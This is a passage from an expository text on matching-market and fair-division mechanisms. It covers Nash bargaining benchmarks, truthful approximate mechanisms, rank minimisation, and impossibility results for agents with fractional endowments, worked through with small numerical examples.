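In Tröbst and Vazirani's market, the agent who gets the bad object can do better by lying. If they claim to value the objects at 1 and 0 like everyone else, the solution treats all agents alike and gives each a uniform draw. The agent's real utility rises from 1 to (2n − 1)/n, which is close to 2 when n is large. A mechanism that leaves someone worse off than a uniform draw would can give that person a strong reason to hide what the unpopular object is worth to them.

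When d = 0, an agent can at most double their utility by lying. Let x be the lottery after an honest report and y the lottery after a lie that multiplies the liar's true utility by α. For each other agent, let r be their utility in y divided by their utility in x.

1. A small step from x towards y can't increase the product for the honest reports, so the terms r − 1 add up to at most 1 − α.
2. A small step from y towards x can't increase the product for the false report. The utility that the liar claims to have can fall by at most 100% of its level, so the terms 1/r − 1 add up to at most 1.
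3. Adding the two inequalities, the terms r + 1/r − 2 add up to at most 2 − α. None of these terms is negative, so α is at most 2.

When the disagreement point is the uniform draw, an agent's report also changes their own dᵢ, which gives them a different reason to lie. Aziz and Brown give an example with five agents and values of 0 or 1. Agents 1 and 2 want only object 1, agents 3 and 4 want only object 2, and agent 5 likes the other three objects. If everyone is honest, each of the first four agents has a 1/2 chance of getting the object they want.

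Suppose agent 2 falsely claims to like object 2 as well. Agent 2's disagreement payoff rises from 1/5 to 2/5, so the Nash solution gives agent 2 an 11/20 chance of object 1 and a 1/10 chance of object 2. Agent 1's chance of object 1 drops to 9/20, so agent 1 now envies agent 2. With d = 0, agent 2 would gain nothing from the lie, since agents 1 to 4 would still get 1/2 each. More generally, when all values are 0 or 1, no group of agents can gain by lying under the solution with d = 0.

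The advantage of setting d to zero is less clear for general values. A factor of 2 is a weak limit, and neither choice of d makes the Nash solution truthful. Zhou's theorem rules out any truthful mechanism that always produces the Nash benchmark, so the truthful mechanism that Abebe and colleagues propose only approximates it.

### When only the scale differs

When the disagreement point d is the uniform draw, adding a constant to all of an agent's values raises her value for d by the same constant, so her gains don't change. Multiplying her values by a positive number multiplies the Nash product by that number, which doesn't change which lottery is best. B therefore gets the same lottery whether she reports values of 2 and 1 or 1 and 0, and the designer doesn't need to know what a value of zero means to her.

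Abebe and colleagues point out a drawback of this invariance. If the agents' values differ only by such shifts and changes of scale, the benchmark is the uniform draw. This is because all the agents agree on what every object is worth once their values are put on a common scale. The lotteries together contain each object once, so the agents' gains over the draw must add up to zero. Since no agent may have a negative gain, every gain must be zero.

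Suppose A values two objects at 10 and 1, while B values them at 2 and 1. The benchmark is a coin toss, worth 5.5 to A and 1.5 to B. With the disagreement point d = 0, the Nash solution gives A object 1 with probability 17/18, which raises A's utility to 9.5 and lowers B's to about 1.06. It favors A because A values object 1 ten times as much as object 2, while B values it only twice as much. These ratios are meaningful only if the agents agree on what zero stands for, such as having no room at all. Otherwise, B may lose most of her chance of getting object 1 just because her scale starts at a different place.

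The benchmark does respond to intensity when there are three or more objects and the agents disagree about the relative sizes of the gaps in value between the objects. In the variant where all three housemates rank the rooms alike but Ada values the garden room much more than the others do, both choices of d produce the same lottery as the pseudomarket, and Ada gets the garden room.

By the same argument, the mechanism in *Multi-Dimensional Matching in Market Design* (Aldridge, 2026) can leave an agent worse off than the uniform draw, the baseline from which it measures gains. Agents rate features of the objects, such as a school's mathematics teaching. The mechanism finds the combination of features that varies most between objects, sorts agents and objects by it, and matches them in order. If that combination accounts for all the differences between the objects and everyone wants more of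 it, the agents' values differ only in scale. No lottery can then improve on the uniform draw for anyone without harming someone else, and matching in order leaves whoever gets the worst object worse off than under the draw.

### Computing the solution

With d = 0, a designer can find the solution quickly. The logarithm of the product is a concave function, so a search that keeps moving uphill can't get stuck at a merely local maximum. One of Hosseini and Vazirani's methods works as follows:

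1. Start from a lottery that gives every agent more than their disagreement payoff.
2. For each agent and object, divide the agent's value for the object by the agent's current gain, so that agents with small gains get large weights.
3. Find the matching with the highest total weight.
4. Mix some of that matching into the lottery, and repeat until there is almost nothing left to gain.

If the search starts from a single matching, the result is already a weighted average of matchings, and the organiser can draw one of them directly. Hosseini and Vazirani solved problems with up to 20,000 agents in minutes, but consider the pseudomarket impractical for more than about ten agents.

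Speed is only a modest reason to use zero rather than the uniform draw as the disagreement point, however, because the same method works for other disagreement points. The main extra task is to find a starting lottery that gives everyone a gain, and sometimes none exists. If even one agent values all the objects equally, that agent's gain over the draw is always zero, so the product is zero for every acceptable lottery and a designer can't use it to choose between them. The designer can avoid this by leaving anyone who cannot gain out of the product, while still requiring that they do no worse than their disagreement payoff.

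### When agents already have rooms

Hosseini and Vazirani also consider agents who start with endowments, such as students who already have a room and want a different one next year. In these models, dᵢ is the value to agent i of what it starts with. They also include versions for agents who value additional units of a good less and less, or who want goods in particular combinations.

For the four homeowners in the discussion of top trading cycles (TTC), only two trades leave nobody with a house worse than their own. TTC always chooses the trade that includes Finn, so Gita keeps her house. A lottery between the two trades would give all four owners an expected gain. Suppose the organiser allows only these trades, everyone values moving to their favourite house at 1, and Eve values moving to Gita's at 1/2. If q is the chance of the TTC trade, the expected gains are 1 for Dan, (1 + q)/2 for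 Eve, q for Finn and 1 − q for Gita. The Nash solution maximises the product of these gains, so q = 1/√3, or about 0.58, and Gita gets Dan's house 42% of the time.

Gita's gain depends on Eve's honesty, because Eve can still secure Finn's house by claiming to prefer her own to Gita's.

The endowment model also protects tenants less than TTC does, because its guarantee applies only before the draw. A student could still end up with a worse room unless the organiser excluded every matching with that outcome from the lottery, as in the example with the four owners.

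The students' gains depend on how good their current rooms are. Hosseini and Vazirani's bound implies that if every student values a uniform draw at least twice as much as their current room, each gets at least a third of the gain the draw would bring. If the draw is worth only 25% more, the guaranteed share falls to a sixth. If any student already has their favourite room, the model's assumption that everyone can gain fails.

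*One-Sided Matching Markets with Endowments* (2020) studies the case in which each student finds each room either acceptable or unacceptable. In this case, the Nash bargaining solution always consists of rational numbers. It is also the equilibrium of a specially designed market with a price for each room and a price adjustment for each student.

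## When do approximate mechanisms leave someone worse off than a random draw?

The truthful mechanism that Abebe and colleagues propose gives every agent at least some fraction of the Nash benchmark. Such a mechanism can leave an agent below their reservation utility even when the benchmark does not. Suppose the benchmark gives agent i a utility u*ᵢ that is at least the reservation utility rᵢ, and a mechanism guarantees at least u*ᵢ/b. This ensures only that agent i gets at least rᵢ/b. An agent whose benchmark utility is at least b times their reservation utility is safe, but one whose benchmark utility equals their reservation utility falls below it whenever the mechanism delivers less than the full benchmark. When the agents' values differ only in scale, every agent is in this second position, because the benchmark is then the uniform draw itself.

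A promise about gains does not have this problem. If agent i gets at least rᵢ + (u*ᵢ − rᵢ)/b, the second term is never negative, so nobody ends up below rᵢ. For the three housemates and b = 2, the two promises compare as follows:

| Expected utility | Ada | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform draw | 4.67 | 6.33 | 6.33 |
| Nash benchmark (d = uniform draw) | 5.84 | 8.29 | 8.50 |
| Half the benchmark utility | 2.92 | 4.14 | 4.25 |
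| Half the benchmark gain | 5.25 | 7.31 | 7.42 |

The organiser can produce the last row by tossing a coin and running the benchmark lottery on heads and the uniform draw on tails. But this only halves what a housemate can gain by lying. To make honest reporting each agent's best choice, a mechanism has to cut agents' shares by different amounts, depending on what they report, and then it can no longer give everyone their fallback at once. If Ada's share falls by more than Ben's, she needs more of the uniform draw to make up for it, including a share of the loft that Ben may already hold.

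### Throwing part of each share away

Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel (2012), in *Mechanism Design for Fair Division*, found a way to set those cuts for divisible items, of which an agent may receive any amount. Their benchmark, proportional fairness, is the Nash solution with a disagreement point of zero. Without the rule that everyone gets exactly one object, it gives each agent at least the value of an equal share of everything. Their partial allocation mechanism has four steps:

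1. Find the allocation that maximises the product of all the agents' reported utilities.
2. For each agent i, find the allocation that would maximise the product of the other agents' utilities if i were absent.
3. Divide the others' product in step 1 by their product in step 2. The result, fᵢ, is at most 1, and it is smaller the more i's presence costs the others.
4. Give agent i the fraction fᵢ of each item in their step 1 bundle, and throw the rest away.

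Agent i ends up with fᵢ times the utility of the step 1 bundle, which equals the product of everyone's utilities in step 1 divided by a number that i's report cannot affect. So i wants the mechanism to maximise the product of i's true utility and the others' reported ones, and an honest report makes it do so. Cole and colleagues compare the discarded share to a payment. An agent who claims more of the contested items loses a larger part of the bundle, although nobody receives what the agent loses.

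The loss has a limit. Moving from the step 1 allocation to the one without i costs agent i 100% of their utility. At the Nash solution the percentage changes can't add up to more than zero, so the other agents' gains add up to at most 100%. Their product rises most when they all gain equally, by 1/(n − 1) each. Therefore

fᵢ ≥ ((n − 1)/n)ⁿ⁻¹,

which is always more than 1/e, or about 37%.

When n agents all want the same single item, the bound is exact. Each gets 1/n of the item in step 1 and would get 1/(n − 1) if somebody left. The uniform draw would give each agent the full 1/n, so the fraction they keep is also their utility as a share of the draw:

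| Number of agents | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility as a share of the uniform draw | 50% | 44% | 42% | 39% | 37% |

With two agents, the mechanism gives each a quarter of the item and destroys the other half. Both would do better on average by tossing a coin for it. Neither envies the other, and Cole and colleagues prove that the mechanism is envy-free whenever an agent's values for separate items add up. Envy-freeness doesn't guarantee them as much as a random draw here, because the mechanism leaves part of the item unallocated.

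Giving everyone 1/n of each item is also truthful, and it never leaves anyone below an equal share. But if 100 agents each want a different item, equal division gives each agent only 1% of the item they want, while partial allocation gives them all of it, because no agent's presence reduces what the others get. Partial allocation does not guarantee an equal share, but it does guarantee each agent at least 37% of their value in the fair outcome.

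Truthful mechanisms cannot do much better against that benchmark. Cole and colleagues prove that none can guarantee every agent more than (n + 1)/(2n) of their proportionally fair utility, which is 3/4 for two agents and approaches 1/2 as n grows. Suppose two agents each have a different favourite item, worth 1 to them, and a large number of small items are together worth 1 to each agent. The fair outcome gives each agent their favourite and half of the small items, for a utility of 1.5. If one agent pretends to like every item equally, the fair outcome for those reports gives the liar everything except the other agent's favourite. A mechanism that guarantees a fraction ρ of the fair outcome must then give the liar about ρ of those items, and since the report doesn't reveal which one is the liar's favourite, it may have to include ρ of that item. Lying would then give a utility of 2ρ. A truthful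 mechanism must give each agent at least that much for reporting honestly, but they can't both get more than 1.5, so ρ is at most 3/4.

In crowded markets a second mechanism by Cole and colleagues does better. It uses the prices that would clear the market if each agent had a budget of 1. It guarantees every agent a fraction of the fair outcome equal to the smallest ratio, across all items, of the item's price to that price rounded up to a whole number. A price of 10.5, for example, gives a ratio of 10.5/11, or about 95%. When n agents all want one item, its price is n, so the ratio is 1 and nobody does worse than in a random draw. The researchers had in mind the sale of Czechoslovakia's state firms in the early 1990s, when over 90% of eligible citizens bought vouchers to bid for shares in 1,491 companies.

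### Improving the draw for half the agents at a time

In a matching problem, withholding part of an agent's share means that the agent may end up with no room at all. Abebe and colleagues use random sampling to get round this. Their randomized partial improvement (RPI) mechanism treats everyone as if they already held a uniform draw, and then works as follows:

1. Pick half the agents at random, rounding up if the number is odd.
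2. Run partial allocation on this sample, with all the objects available, and measure each agent's utility as a gain over the uniform draw.
3. Give each sampled agent half of the result. Fill the rest of their probability with a uniform draw from the objects.
4. Repeat the procedure with the other agents and whatever probability is left of each object. When fewer than four agents remain, they share it equally.

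The halving ensures there are enough objects. Half the agents, taking at most half a unit each, use at most a quarter of the objects. A second quarter supplies the other half of their assignment through a uniform draw, and a third quarter replaces whatever partial allocation withheld. In total the sample uses half the objects, and the rest go to the remaining half of the agents. RPI is truthful because an agent's report matters only in the round that samples them. By then earlier rounds have fixed the supply, and partial allocation makes truthful reporting optimal.

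Suppose four agents value item 1 at 1 and the other three items at 0. A uniform draw gives each of them a 1/4 chance of item 1. Compared with the draw, a unit of item 1 is a gain of 3/4 and a unit of anything else is a loss of 1/4, so the two sampled agents split item 1 and take nothing else in step 2. Each gains half of 3/4, or 3/8. Either would gain 3/4 without the other, so both keep the fraction 1/2, which leaves them with 1/4 of item 1. Step 3 halves this to 1/8 and fills the other 7/8 of their probability with the uniform draw, of which a quarter is item 1. Their chance of getting item 1 is

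1/8 + 7/8 × 1/4 = 11/32.

That leaves 10/32 of item 1 for the other two agents, who get 5/32 each. Both are worse off than under the uniform draw, which would give them 8/32 each. If the sampled agents had to take a full unit of probability in step 2, they would each get item 1 with probability 7/24 and the other two with probability 5/24, still less than the draw's 6/24.

The table adds a case with no conflict, in which each of the four agents wants a different item. It shows each agent's chance of getting the item they want.

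| | In the sample | Outside the sample | Average | Uniform draw | RSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All want item 1 | 11/32 | 5/32 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Each wants a different item | 5/8 | 3/8 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 |

RPI is conservative, which makes it worse than random serial dictatorship (RSD) in the second case, where RSD would give everyone what they want. RPI does better in the earlier example, where only agent 1 has no good alternative to item 1. RSD gives agent 1 that item with probability 1/n. Under RPI, agent 1 is in the first sample at least half the time and then gets at least about half of item 1, so the overall chance is at least about 1/4 however many agents there are.

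In large groups, agents left out of the first sample can do much worse than in a uniform draw. If 1,024 agents all want item 1, the 512 in the first sample are about 37% more likely to get it than in the draw. The 256 in the second sample have about 87% of the chance the draw would give them, and this share keeps shrinking in later samples, to about 1% for the last two agents.

### Before and after the sampling

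Whether this breaks individual rationality depends on whether agents make the comparison before or after the sampling. In the example with four agents, everyone's chance of item 1 before the sampling is the average of 11/32 and 5/32, which is 1/4, the same as in a uniform draw. Because RPI is truthful, an honest agent who makes the comparison before the sampling is never worse off than under the uniform draw.

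Let the number of agents n be even, and let r be the value of the uniform draw to agent i. Let A be the average value to i of i's own lottery when i is in the first sample, and let B be the average value to i of the sampled agents' lotteries when i is not in it.

1. Suppose the sample includes agent k but not i. If i had been in k's place, i could have copied k's report and received k's lottery. Honest reporting is at least as good as copying, so A is at least B.
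2. All n objects together are worth nr to agent i. When i is outside the sample, the n/2 agents in it take lotteries worth nB/2 to i, which leaves objects worth nr − nB/2. An equal share of these is worth 2r − B.
3. Agent i gets at least that much on average. In the last round the agents share equally, and in each earlier round this same argument applies to the agents and objects that are left.
4. Agent i is in the sample half the time, so their expected utility is at least (A + 2r − B)/2 = r + (A − B)/2, which is at least r.

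Agents left out of the sample therefore have a complaint similar to that of the person with the last turn under RSD. RSD is harsher at the corresponding stage, because if everyone wants item 1, the person with the first turn gets it and the others have no chance of getting it. An organiser who uses RPI can also keep the sample secret, so that agents learn only which object they have received. But if agents can withdraw after learning that they are outside the sample, the guarantee no longer gives them a reason to stay.

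Abebe and colleagues' own theorem guarantees that RPI gives every agent at least 1/(4eρ) of their utility under the Nash benchmark, where ρ, discussed below, measures how much the departure of other agents can hurt those who stay. The proof multiplies four losses. An agent is in the first sample with probability at least 1/2; half of a sampled agent's assignment comes from partial allocation; partial allocation may keep only 1/e of the agent's utility under the sample's Nash solution; and that solution may be worse for the agent than the whole group's by a factor of ρ. For agents outside the first sample, the proof uses only the fact that their utility isn't negative. Since 4e is about 10.9, even with ρ = 1 the theorem guarantees an agent whose benchmark utility equals that of the uniform draw only about 9% of it, while the argument from truthfulness guarantees all of it.

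### How losing a competitor can hurt

Abebe and colleagues use three agents and three objects to show how a competitor's departure can hurt someone who stays under the Nash solution:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Agent 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Agent 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

With a disagreement point of zero, agent 1 gets A, agent 2 gets B and agent 3 gets C, each with certainty. If agent 3 leaves, agent 1 gets A or B with equal probability, and agent 2 gets B or C with equal probability. Agent 2's utility then drops from 2 to 1.5, a factor of 4/3.

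Agent 3's presence protected agent 2 by taking away agent 2's second choice. While agent 3 holds C, agent 2 can trade a 1% chance of B only for a 1% chance of A, which it values at zero. Agent 1's utility would rise by 1% and agent 2's would fall by 1%, so the product of utilities wouldn't increase. Once C is free, agent 2 can take a 1% chance of C instead and lose only 0.5%. This trade increases the product, and so do further trades until the two agents have the same utility. An agent with a good second choice gets less from the Nash solution with d = 0 for the same reason that an agent whose worst object is still valuable can end up below the coin toss.

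Abebe and colleagues define ρ as the largest factor by which an agent's utility can fall when some of the others leave. To bound ρ, they show that a large loss for one agent implies large losses for others. If an agent's utility falls by a factor d of 12 or more, the objects that agent lost must have gone to at least d/3 agents whose own utilities each fell by a factor of at least d/4. The objects those agents lost went to an even larger group, and so on. If the first loss were too large, the chain would eventually include every remaining agent, which is impossible because an allocation that makes everyone worse off can't maximise the product.

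In the first version of the paper, this argument put the worst case below a constant times 5^(√(log n)), and an example showed that it grows at least as fast as log n/log log n. A later version narrowed the range to between 2^(√(log n)/2) and 2^(2√(log n)), up to constant factors. For 65,536 agents, these expressions equal 4 and 256. Both grow more slowly than any fixed power of n, while ordinal mechanisms can fall short of the benchmark by a factor of n − 1, so RPI has a better worst case than every ordinal mechanism once n is large enough.

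With the constants in the later proof, 4eρ drops below n − 1 only with roughly 6,000 agents or more. In smaller groups, the stronger guarantee is that, before sampling, RPI is at least as good as the uniform draw, which is always within a factor of n of the benchmark. The researchers describe the examples behind the lower bound on ρ as quite artificial, so typical losses may be much smaller. They left open whether some other truthful mechanism can guarantee every agent a constant fraction of the benchmark.

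### Maximising total value

An exact mechanism can also leave someone worse off than a random draw if it maximises the wrong quantity, such as the sum of the agents' values. Suppose one agent values two objects at 10 and 0, and another values them at 6 and 5. Giving the first object to the first agent yields a total of 15, while the other matching yields 6, so the mechanism chooses the first matching. The second agent gets an object worth 5 to them, but a coin toss would have given them an expected value of 5.5.

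Tröbst and Vazirani give a similar case with two courses, which student A rates 10 and 1 and student B rates 10 and 9. Assigning A to the first course and B to the second gives a total of 19, compared with an average of 15 under a coin toss, but Tröbst and Vazirani note that B then envies A. B is also worse off than under the coin toss, getting 9 instead of an expected 9.5.

The shortfall in these two cases is small because the second object is nearly as good as the first, but the method doesn't limit it. If the second agent's values were 6 and 0 instead of 6 and 5, giving the first object to the first agent would still maximize the total. The second agent would then get nothing, while the coin toss was worth 3. The Nash solution with d = 0 never leaves an agent with nothing, since a utility of zero for any agent makes the whole product zero.

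Putting everyone on the same scale limits the influence an agent gains by reporting larger numbers, but maximizing the total can still leave someone worse off than a random draw. Suppose all three housemates give their best room a 10 and their worst a 0. The highest total is 24, with Ben in the loft, Cleo in the garden room and Ada in the street room, which she values at 4. That is less than the 4.67 she expects from the uniform draw and the 7 she expects under RSD. Ada loses because her second choice is the room that Ben and Cleo like least.

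Respecting the draw can lower total value, however. As Abebe and colleagues recount, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues showed in 2014 that, with values on a common scale, the total under RSD can fall short of the maximum by a factor that grows like √n. No ordinal mechanism has a better growth rate. Abebe and colleagues also point out that the total can be high even when some agents are harmed, as long as others benefit enough.

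### Minimising the average rank

School districts often announce how many children got their first choice, how many their second, and so on. Troyan (2022), in *Non-Obvious Manipulability of the Rank-Minimizing Mechanism*, studies a rule that targets these figures directly. It counts a first choice as 1, a second choice as 2 and so on, and selects an assignment with the lowest average. Troyan discusses work by Featherstone, who reports that Teach For America, which places teachers in American schools, uses the rank distribution when it selects its assignments.

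For the three housemates, the lowest possible sum of ranks is 4, and only one matching achieves it:

| Ada | Ben | Cleo | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street (2) | Loft (1) | Garden (1) | 4 |
| Loft (1) | Street (3) | Garden (1) | 5 |
| Loft (1) | Garden (2) | Street (3) | 6 |
| Street (2) | Garden (2) | Loft (2) | 6 |
| Garden (3) | Loft (1) | Street (3) | 7 |
| Garden (3) | Street (3) | Loft (2) | 8 |

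Ada again gets the street room for certain. Moving her there from the loft drops her one rank, while sending Ben there would drop him two. *Investigating the Characteristics of One-Sided Matching Mechanisms* (Hosseini, Larson and Cohen, 2017) uses the same three rankings to compare RSD with probabilistic serial (PS), both of which give Ada an even chance of the loft.

Counting ranks treats the difference in value between consecutive ranks as equal. If the loft, the street room and the garden room were worth 10, 5 and 0 to Ada, the street room would be as good as the uniform draw. She actually values the street room at 4, which makes it slightly worse than the draw. If it were worth only 1 to her, she would get 1 instead of the draw's expected 3.67. Her ranking is the same in all three cases, so the rule treats them identically.

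Only one matching has the lowest sum, so no way of breaking ties could help Ada. Okumura (2024), in *Strategic Analysis of Fair Rank-Minimizing Mechanisms with Agent Refusal Option*, cites a general result by Feizi that minimising ranks is incompatible with the equal division lower bound. Rank minimisation is a stronger form of efficiency than ordinal efficiency, which is compatible with the bound, since PS satisfies both. However, *Fairness and Efficiency* shows that a strategy-proof mechanism can't in general combine ordinal efficiency with the bound.

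Minimising the sum of ranks isn't strategy-proof either, because Ada can gain by misreporting her ranking. Suppose she claims to like the street room least, and the organiser picks at random among the matchings with the lowest sum. Sending her to the street room now appears to add two ranks to the sum, the same as sending Ben there, so two matchings tie at 5. She gets the loft half the time and the street room otherwise. Her expected utility rises from 4 to 7, and she would gain with any values that fit her true ranking.

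Troyan argues that participants may not notice such opportunities. He calls a lie obvious if its best possible outcome is better than honesty's best, or its worst is better than honesty's worst, across all reports the other agents could make. Whether or not Ada lies, she could get the loft or end up in the garden room, depending on the others' reports. Her lie is therefore not obvious, and Troyan proves that no lie is obvious under this rule. But to notice her opportunity, Ada needs to know only that hardly anyone else wants the street room, and in a small house or a well-known school district people may well know which options are unpopular.

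### The right to refuse

If people have a guaranteed outside option, such as a private flat, the organiser could let them turn down their assignment and take that option instead, so nobody would end up with something worse. But Okumura shows that under rank minimisation this right encourages people to lie.

In a variant of the example, private flats open to all three housemates replace the street room, and everyone can include the flats in their ranking. Ada ranks the loft first, a flat second and the garden room third. The sums are the same as before, so she gets a flat. If she lies and moves the flats to the bottom of her list, she again gets an even chance of the loft. Before, this lie was risky because she could have ended up in the garden room if Ben and Cleo had reported different rankings. Now she can refuse the garden room and take a flat instead.

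Okumura calls this an outside option demotion strategy, and proves that such strategies can be at least as good as honesty whatever the others report, and sometimes better. The others may be worse off, because if Ada gets the garden room and refuses it, the room stays empty even though Ben or Cleo might have wanted it. Okumura cites earlier work on refusals in practice, including a finding that about 10% of students withdrew from their places in New York City's public high schools. His proposed remedy keeps honesty from being a dominated strategy, but it gives people a reason to rank the outside option higher than they really do, and so to report fewer objects as acceptable.

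### Good averages can hide a bad outcome

*The cost of strategy-proofness in school choice* (Ortega and Klein, 2022) compares minimising ranks with deferred acceptance and top trading cycles (TTC). Troyan reports that minimising ranks outperforms both on important measures of efficiency and fairness, in large simulated markets and in data from Hungarian secondary school admissions. Ortega and Klein consider it particularly suitable where schools' priorities are only random lottery numbers, as in Amsterdam. A uniform draw is a natural standard of equal treatment in such places, since no child has a prior claim to any school.

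But the average rank can improve while someone falls below that standard. In the housemates' example, rank minimisation gives an average rank of 1.33, compared with 1.56 under RSD and 2 under the uniform draw. It also looks more equal, because nobody ever gets their last choice, whereas under RSD somebody does half the time. Yet it is the only one of the three that gives Ada no chance of the loft.

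A district could check for such cases from the rankings alone. For each child and each k, it would compare the child's chance of a place at one of their top k schools under the mechanism with their chance in a uniform draw of all the places. If the mechanism gives a lower chance for any k, the child does worse than in the draw under some values that fit their ranking. Whether the child is worse off under their actual values depends on how much they prefer one school to the next, which the rankings don't show.

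## What if agents own chances rather than objects?

Some agents are in between a tenant with her own room and a newcomer who can fall back only on a uniform random draw. They might own a half-chance of each of two rooms, or the right to use a flat for six months of the year. Economists call such holdings fractional endowments. *House allocation with fractional endowments* (Athanassoglou and Sethuraman, 2010) describes them with a table in which each row is an agent, each column is a house, and each cell is the share of that house the agent owns. In the simplest case, every row and column adds up to one.

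The three housemates could start with any of these endowments:

| | Ada | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outright ownership | Loft | Garden | Street |
| Equal shares | 1/3 of each room | 1/3 of each room | 1/3 of each room |
| Split ownership | 1/2 loft, 1/2 garden | 1/2 loft, 1/2 garden | Street |

The first row is the kind of market that top trading cycles (TTC) solves, and the second is the uniform draw. The third might arise if Ada and Ben had shared the two better rooms, swapping halfway through the year.

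SD-individual rationality (SD-IR) applies to all three rows in the same way: each agent's lottery must stochastically dominate their endowment. With split ownership, Ada and Ben each own half of their favourite room, the loft, so each must keep half of it. Ben's other half is the garden room, his second choice, and he will accept nothing worse. Ada would rather have the street room than the garden room, while Cleo prefers the garden room, so those two swap half of each. This is the only efficient outcome that meets everyone's guarantee:

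| | Loft | Garden | Street | Expected utility | Value of endowment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 7 | 5 |
| Ben | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Cleo | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 5 | 0 |

Random serial dictatorship (RSD) and probabilistic serial (PS) ignore what Ben owns and would give him only 6.5 and 7.25.

If the shares are periods of time, nobody has to risk a bad draw. Ada can have the loft, Ben the garden room and Cleo the street room for six months. Then Ada moves to the street room, Ben to the loft and Cleo to the garden room. Athanassoglou and Sethuraman also suggest using the model to improve an existing lottery. The organiser treats each agent's chances in the lottery as that agent's endowment and looks for trades that everyone would accept.

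### Three impossibility results

With outright ownership, TTC is individually rational, efficient and strategy-proof. Difficulties first appeared when researchers also required fairness. In *The probabilistic serial mechanism with private endowments*, Yılmaz (2010) studied problems in which some agents own a whole house and others own nothing. Owners may do better than others because of what they own, so he ruled out only justified envy. Agent A's envy of agent B is justified if B would also find A's lottery acceptable, given what B owns. Yılmaz showed that individual rationality, no justified envy and strategy-proofness are incompatible.

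Athanassoglou and Sethuraman found that, if the mechanism must also be efficient, even weak strategy-proofness, which excludes only lies that produce a dominating lottery, is too much to ask. Three owners are enough to show the conflict:

| Owner | Owns | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c | a | b | c |
| 2 | a | c | a | b |
| 3 | b | a | c | b |

Owner 2 can't receive any of b because she likes it less than her own house. If she kept any of a, she could swap it for a share of c with someone who prefers a, so efficiency requires that she get all of c. Owners 1 and 3 divide a and b, and any division is acceptable to both. Each must therefore get half of a and half of b, or one of them would have justified envy. But if owner 1 claims to like b least, neither owner 1 nor owner 2 can receive any of it. Owner 3 then keeps b, and efficiency requires that owner 1 get all of a.

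Everyone in this example owns a whole house, so the conflict comes from fairness, not from fractional ownership. TTC would give house a to owner 1 and leave owner 3 with house b. Owner 3 would then have justified envy, since owner 1 prefers house b to owner 1's original house.

Athanassoglou and Sethuraman's next result drops fairness and relies on fractional ownership instead. If four agents each own a quarter of every house, no mechanism can be SD-IR, SD-efficient and fully strategy-proof at once. The proof uses the fact that, under a strategy-proof mechanism, an agent who rearranges their k favourite houses can't change their total chance of getting one of those k. Athanassoglou and Sethuraman apply this fact to six sets of rankings and reach a contradiction, in which one agent must get 3/4 of a house and another more than 1/4 of it.

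Letting people trade equal shares therefore doesn't produce a truthful and efficient mechanism. When shares are equal, weak strategy-proofness is compatible with the other two properties, since PS has all three. Athanassoglou and Sethuraman asked whether this holds for every endowment.

### Five owners and a disputed half

Aziz proved that it isn't, using five agents who each own half of two houses:

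| Agent | Owns half of | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | C, A, B, D, E |
| 2 | C and E | E, A, B, C, D |
| 3 | A and D | A, D, B, C, E |
| 4 | B and D | B, D, A, C, E |
| 5 | C and E | E, C, A, B, D |

SD-IR forces agents 3, 4 and 5 to keep exactly what they have:

1. Agents 2 and 5 each own half of E and like it best, so each keeps half and nobody else gets any.
2. Agents 1, 2 and 5 like D less than both of the houses they own, so none of them can take any of it. All of D must go to agents 3 and 4.
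3. Agents 3 and 4 each own halves of their two favourite houses, so they can't take anything else. Each must keep at least half of their first choice, which leaves room for at most half of D. Since the two of them must take all of D, each gets exactly half.
4. Agent 5 also owns halves of two favourites. With half of E already fixed, the rest must be half of C.

That leaves a trade between agents 1 and 2. Agent 1 most wants agent 2's half of C, and agent 2 would give it up for half of either A or B. Efficiency requires that agent 1 get all of it. But both agents prefer A to B, so they disagree about whether agent 1 should give up half of A or half of B in return.

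If the mechanism lets agent 1 keep A and pay with B, agent 2 can claim to prefer C to B, which makes B unacceptable as payment. Under these reports, agent 1 pays with A in the only efficient outcome that meets the guarantees.

If the mechanism gives agent 2 any part of A, agent 1 can claim that A is their favourite house. SD-IR then requires that agent 1 keep half of A, and the only efficient outcome is for agent 1 to trade away B.

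Both lies produce a dominating lottery, so whatever the mechanism chooses, one of the two agents can gain even by the weak standard. Eve used the same tactic in the market for whole houses when she claimed to like her own house better than she did. TTC could avoid the problem in that market by choosing the trade she would have lied to get, but here two agents can use the tactic against each other.

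### Giving up one property

Aziz shows that any two of the three properties are compatible. Returning everyone's endowment fails only efficiency, and PS, run as if nobody owned anything, fails only SD-IR. To get both SD-IR and SD-efficiency, an organiser can choose numerical values that fit the rankings, then pick the lottery with the highest total value among those that meet the guarantees. This lottery is SD-efficient because any lottery that dominated it for everyone would have a higher total.

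The conflict also disappears if the designer accepts ex post efficiency instead of SD-efficiency. Altuntaş and Phan (2022), in *Trading Probabilities Along Cycles*, discuss mixtures of TTC rules, which work like this. By the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem, the organiser can turn the endowments into a lottery over patterns of outright ownership. For Aziz's five agents, one toss of a coin is enough:

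| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Agent 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owns on heads | A | C | D | B | E |
| Owns on tails | B | E | A | D | C |

The organiser tosses the coin and runs TTC on the result. Nobody gets a house worse than the one the coin gave them, so on average everyone does at least as well as with their endowment. Reports don't affect the coin, and TTC is strategy-proof whichever way it lands, so the whole procedure is strategy-proof.

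If everyone is honest, agents 1 and 2 trade A for C on heads, and nobody trades on tails. If agent 1 claims to like A best, agent 1 keeps A on heads. Under the reported rankings, both agents would then like to exchange agent 1's half-chance of B, which comes on tails, for agent 2's half-chance of C, which comes on heads. They never hold those two houses at the same time, so an SD-efficient mechanism would have to make the exchange for them, which is why the lie works in Aziz's proof.

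Altuntaş and Phan also propose rules that trade the shares themselves. Each agent points to their favourite house, and each house points to the first of its owners on a priority list. When a cycle forms, each member trades an amount equal to the smallest share in the cycle, then everyone points again. All these rules are SD-efficient, but if even one agent owns parts of two houses, none of them is both SD-IR and strategy-proof. This result covers only these rules, so some other rule might still have all three properties for certain endowments.

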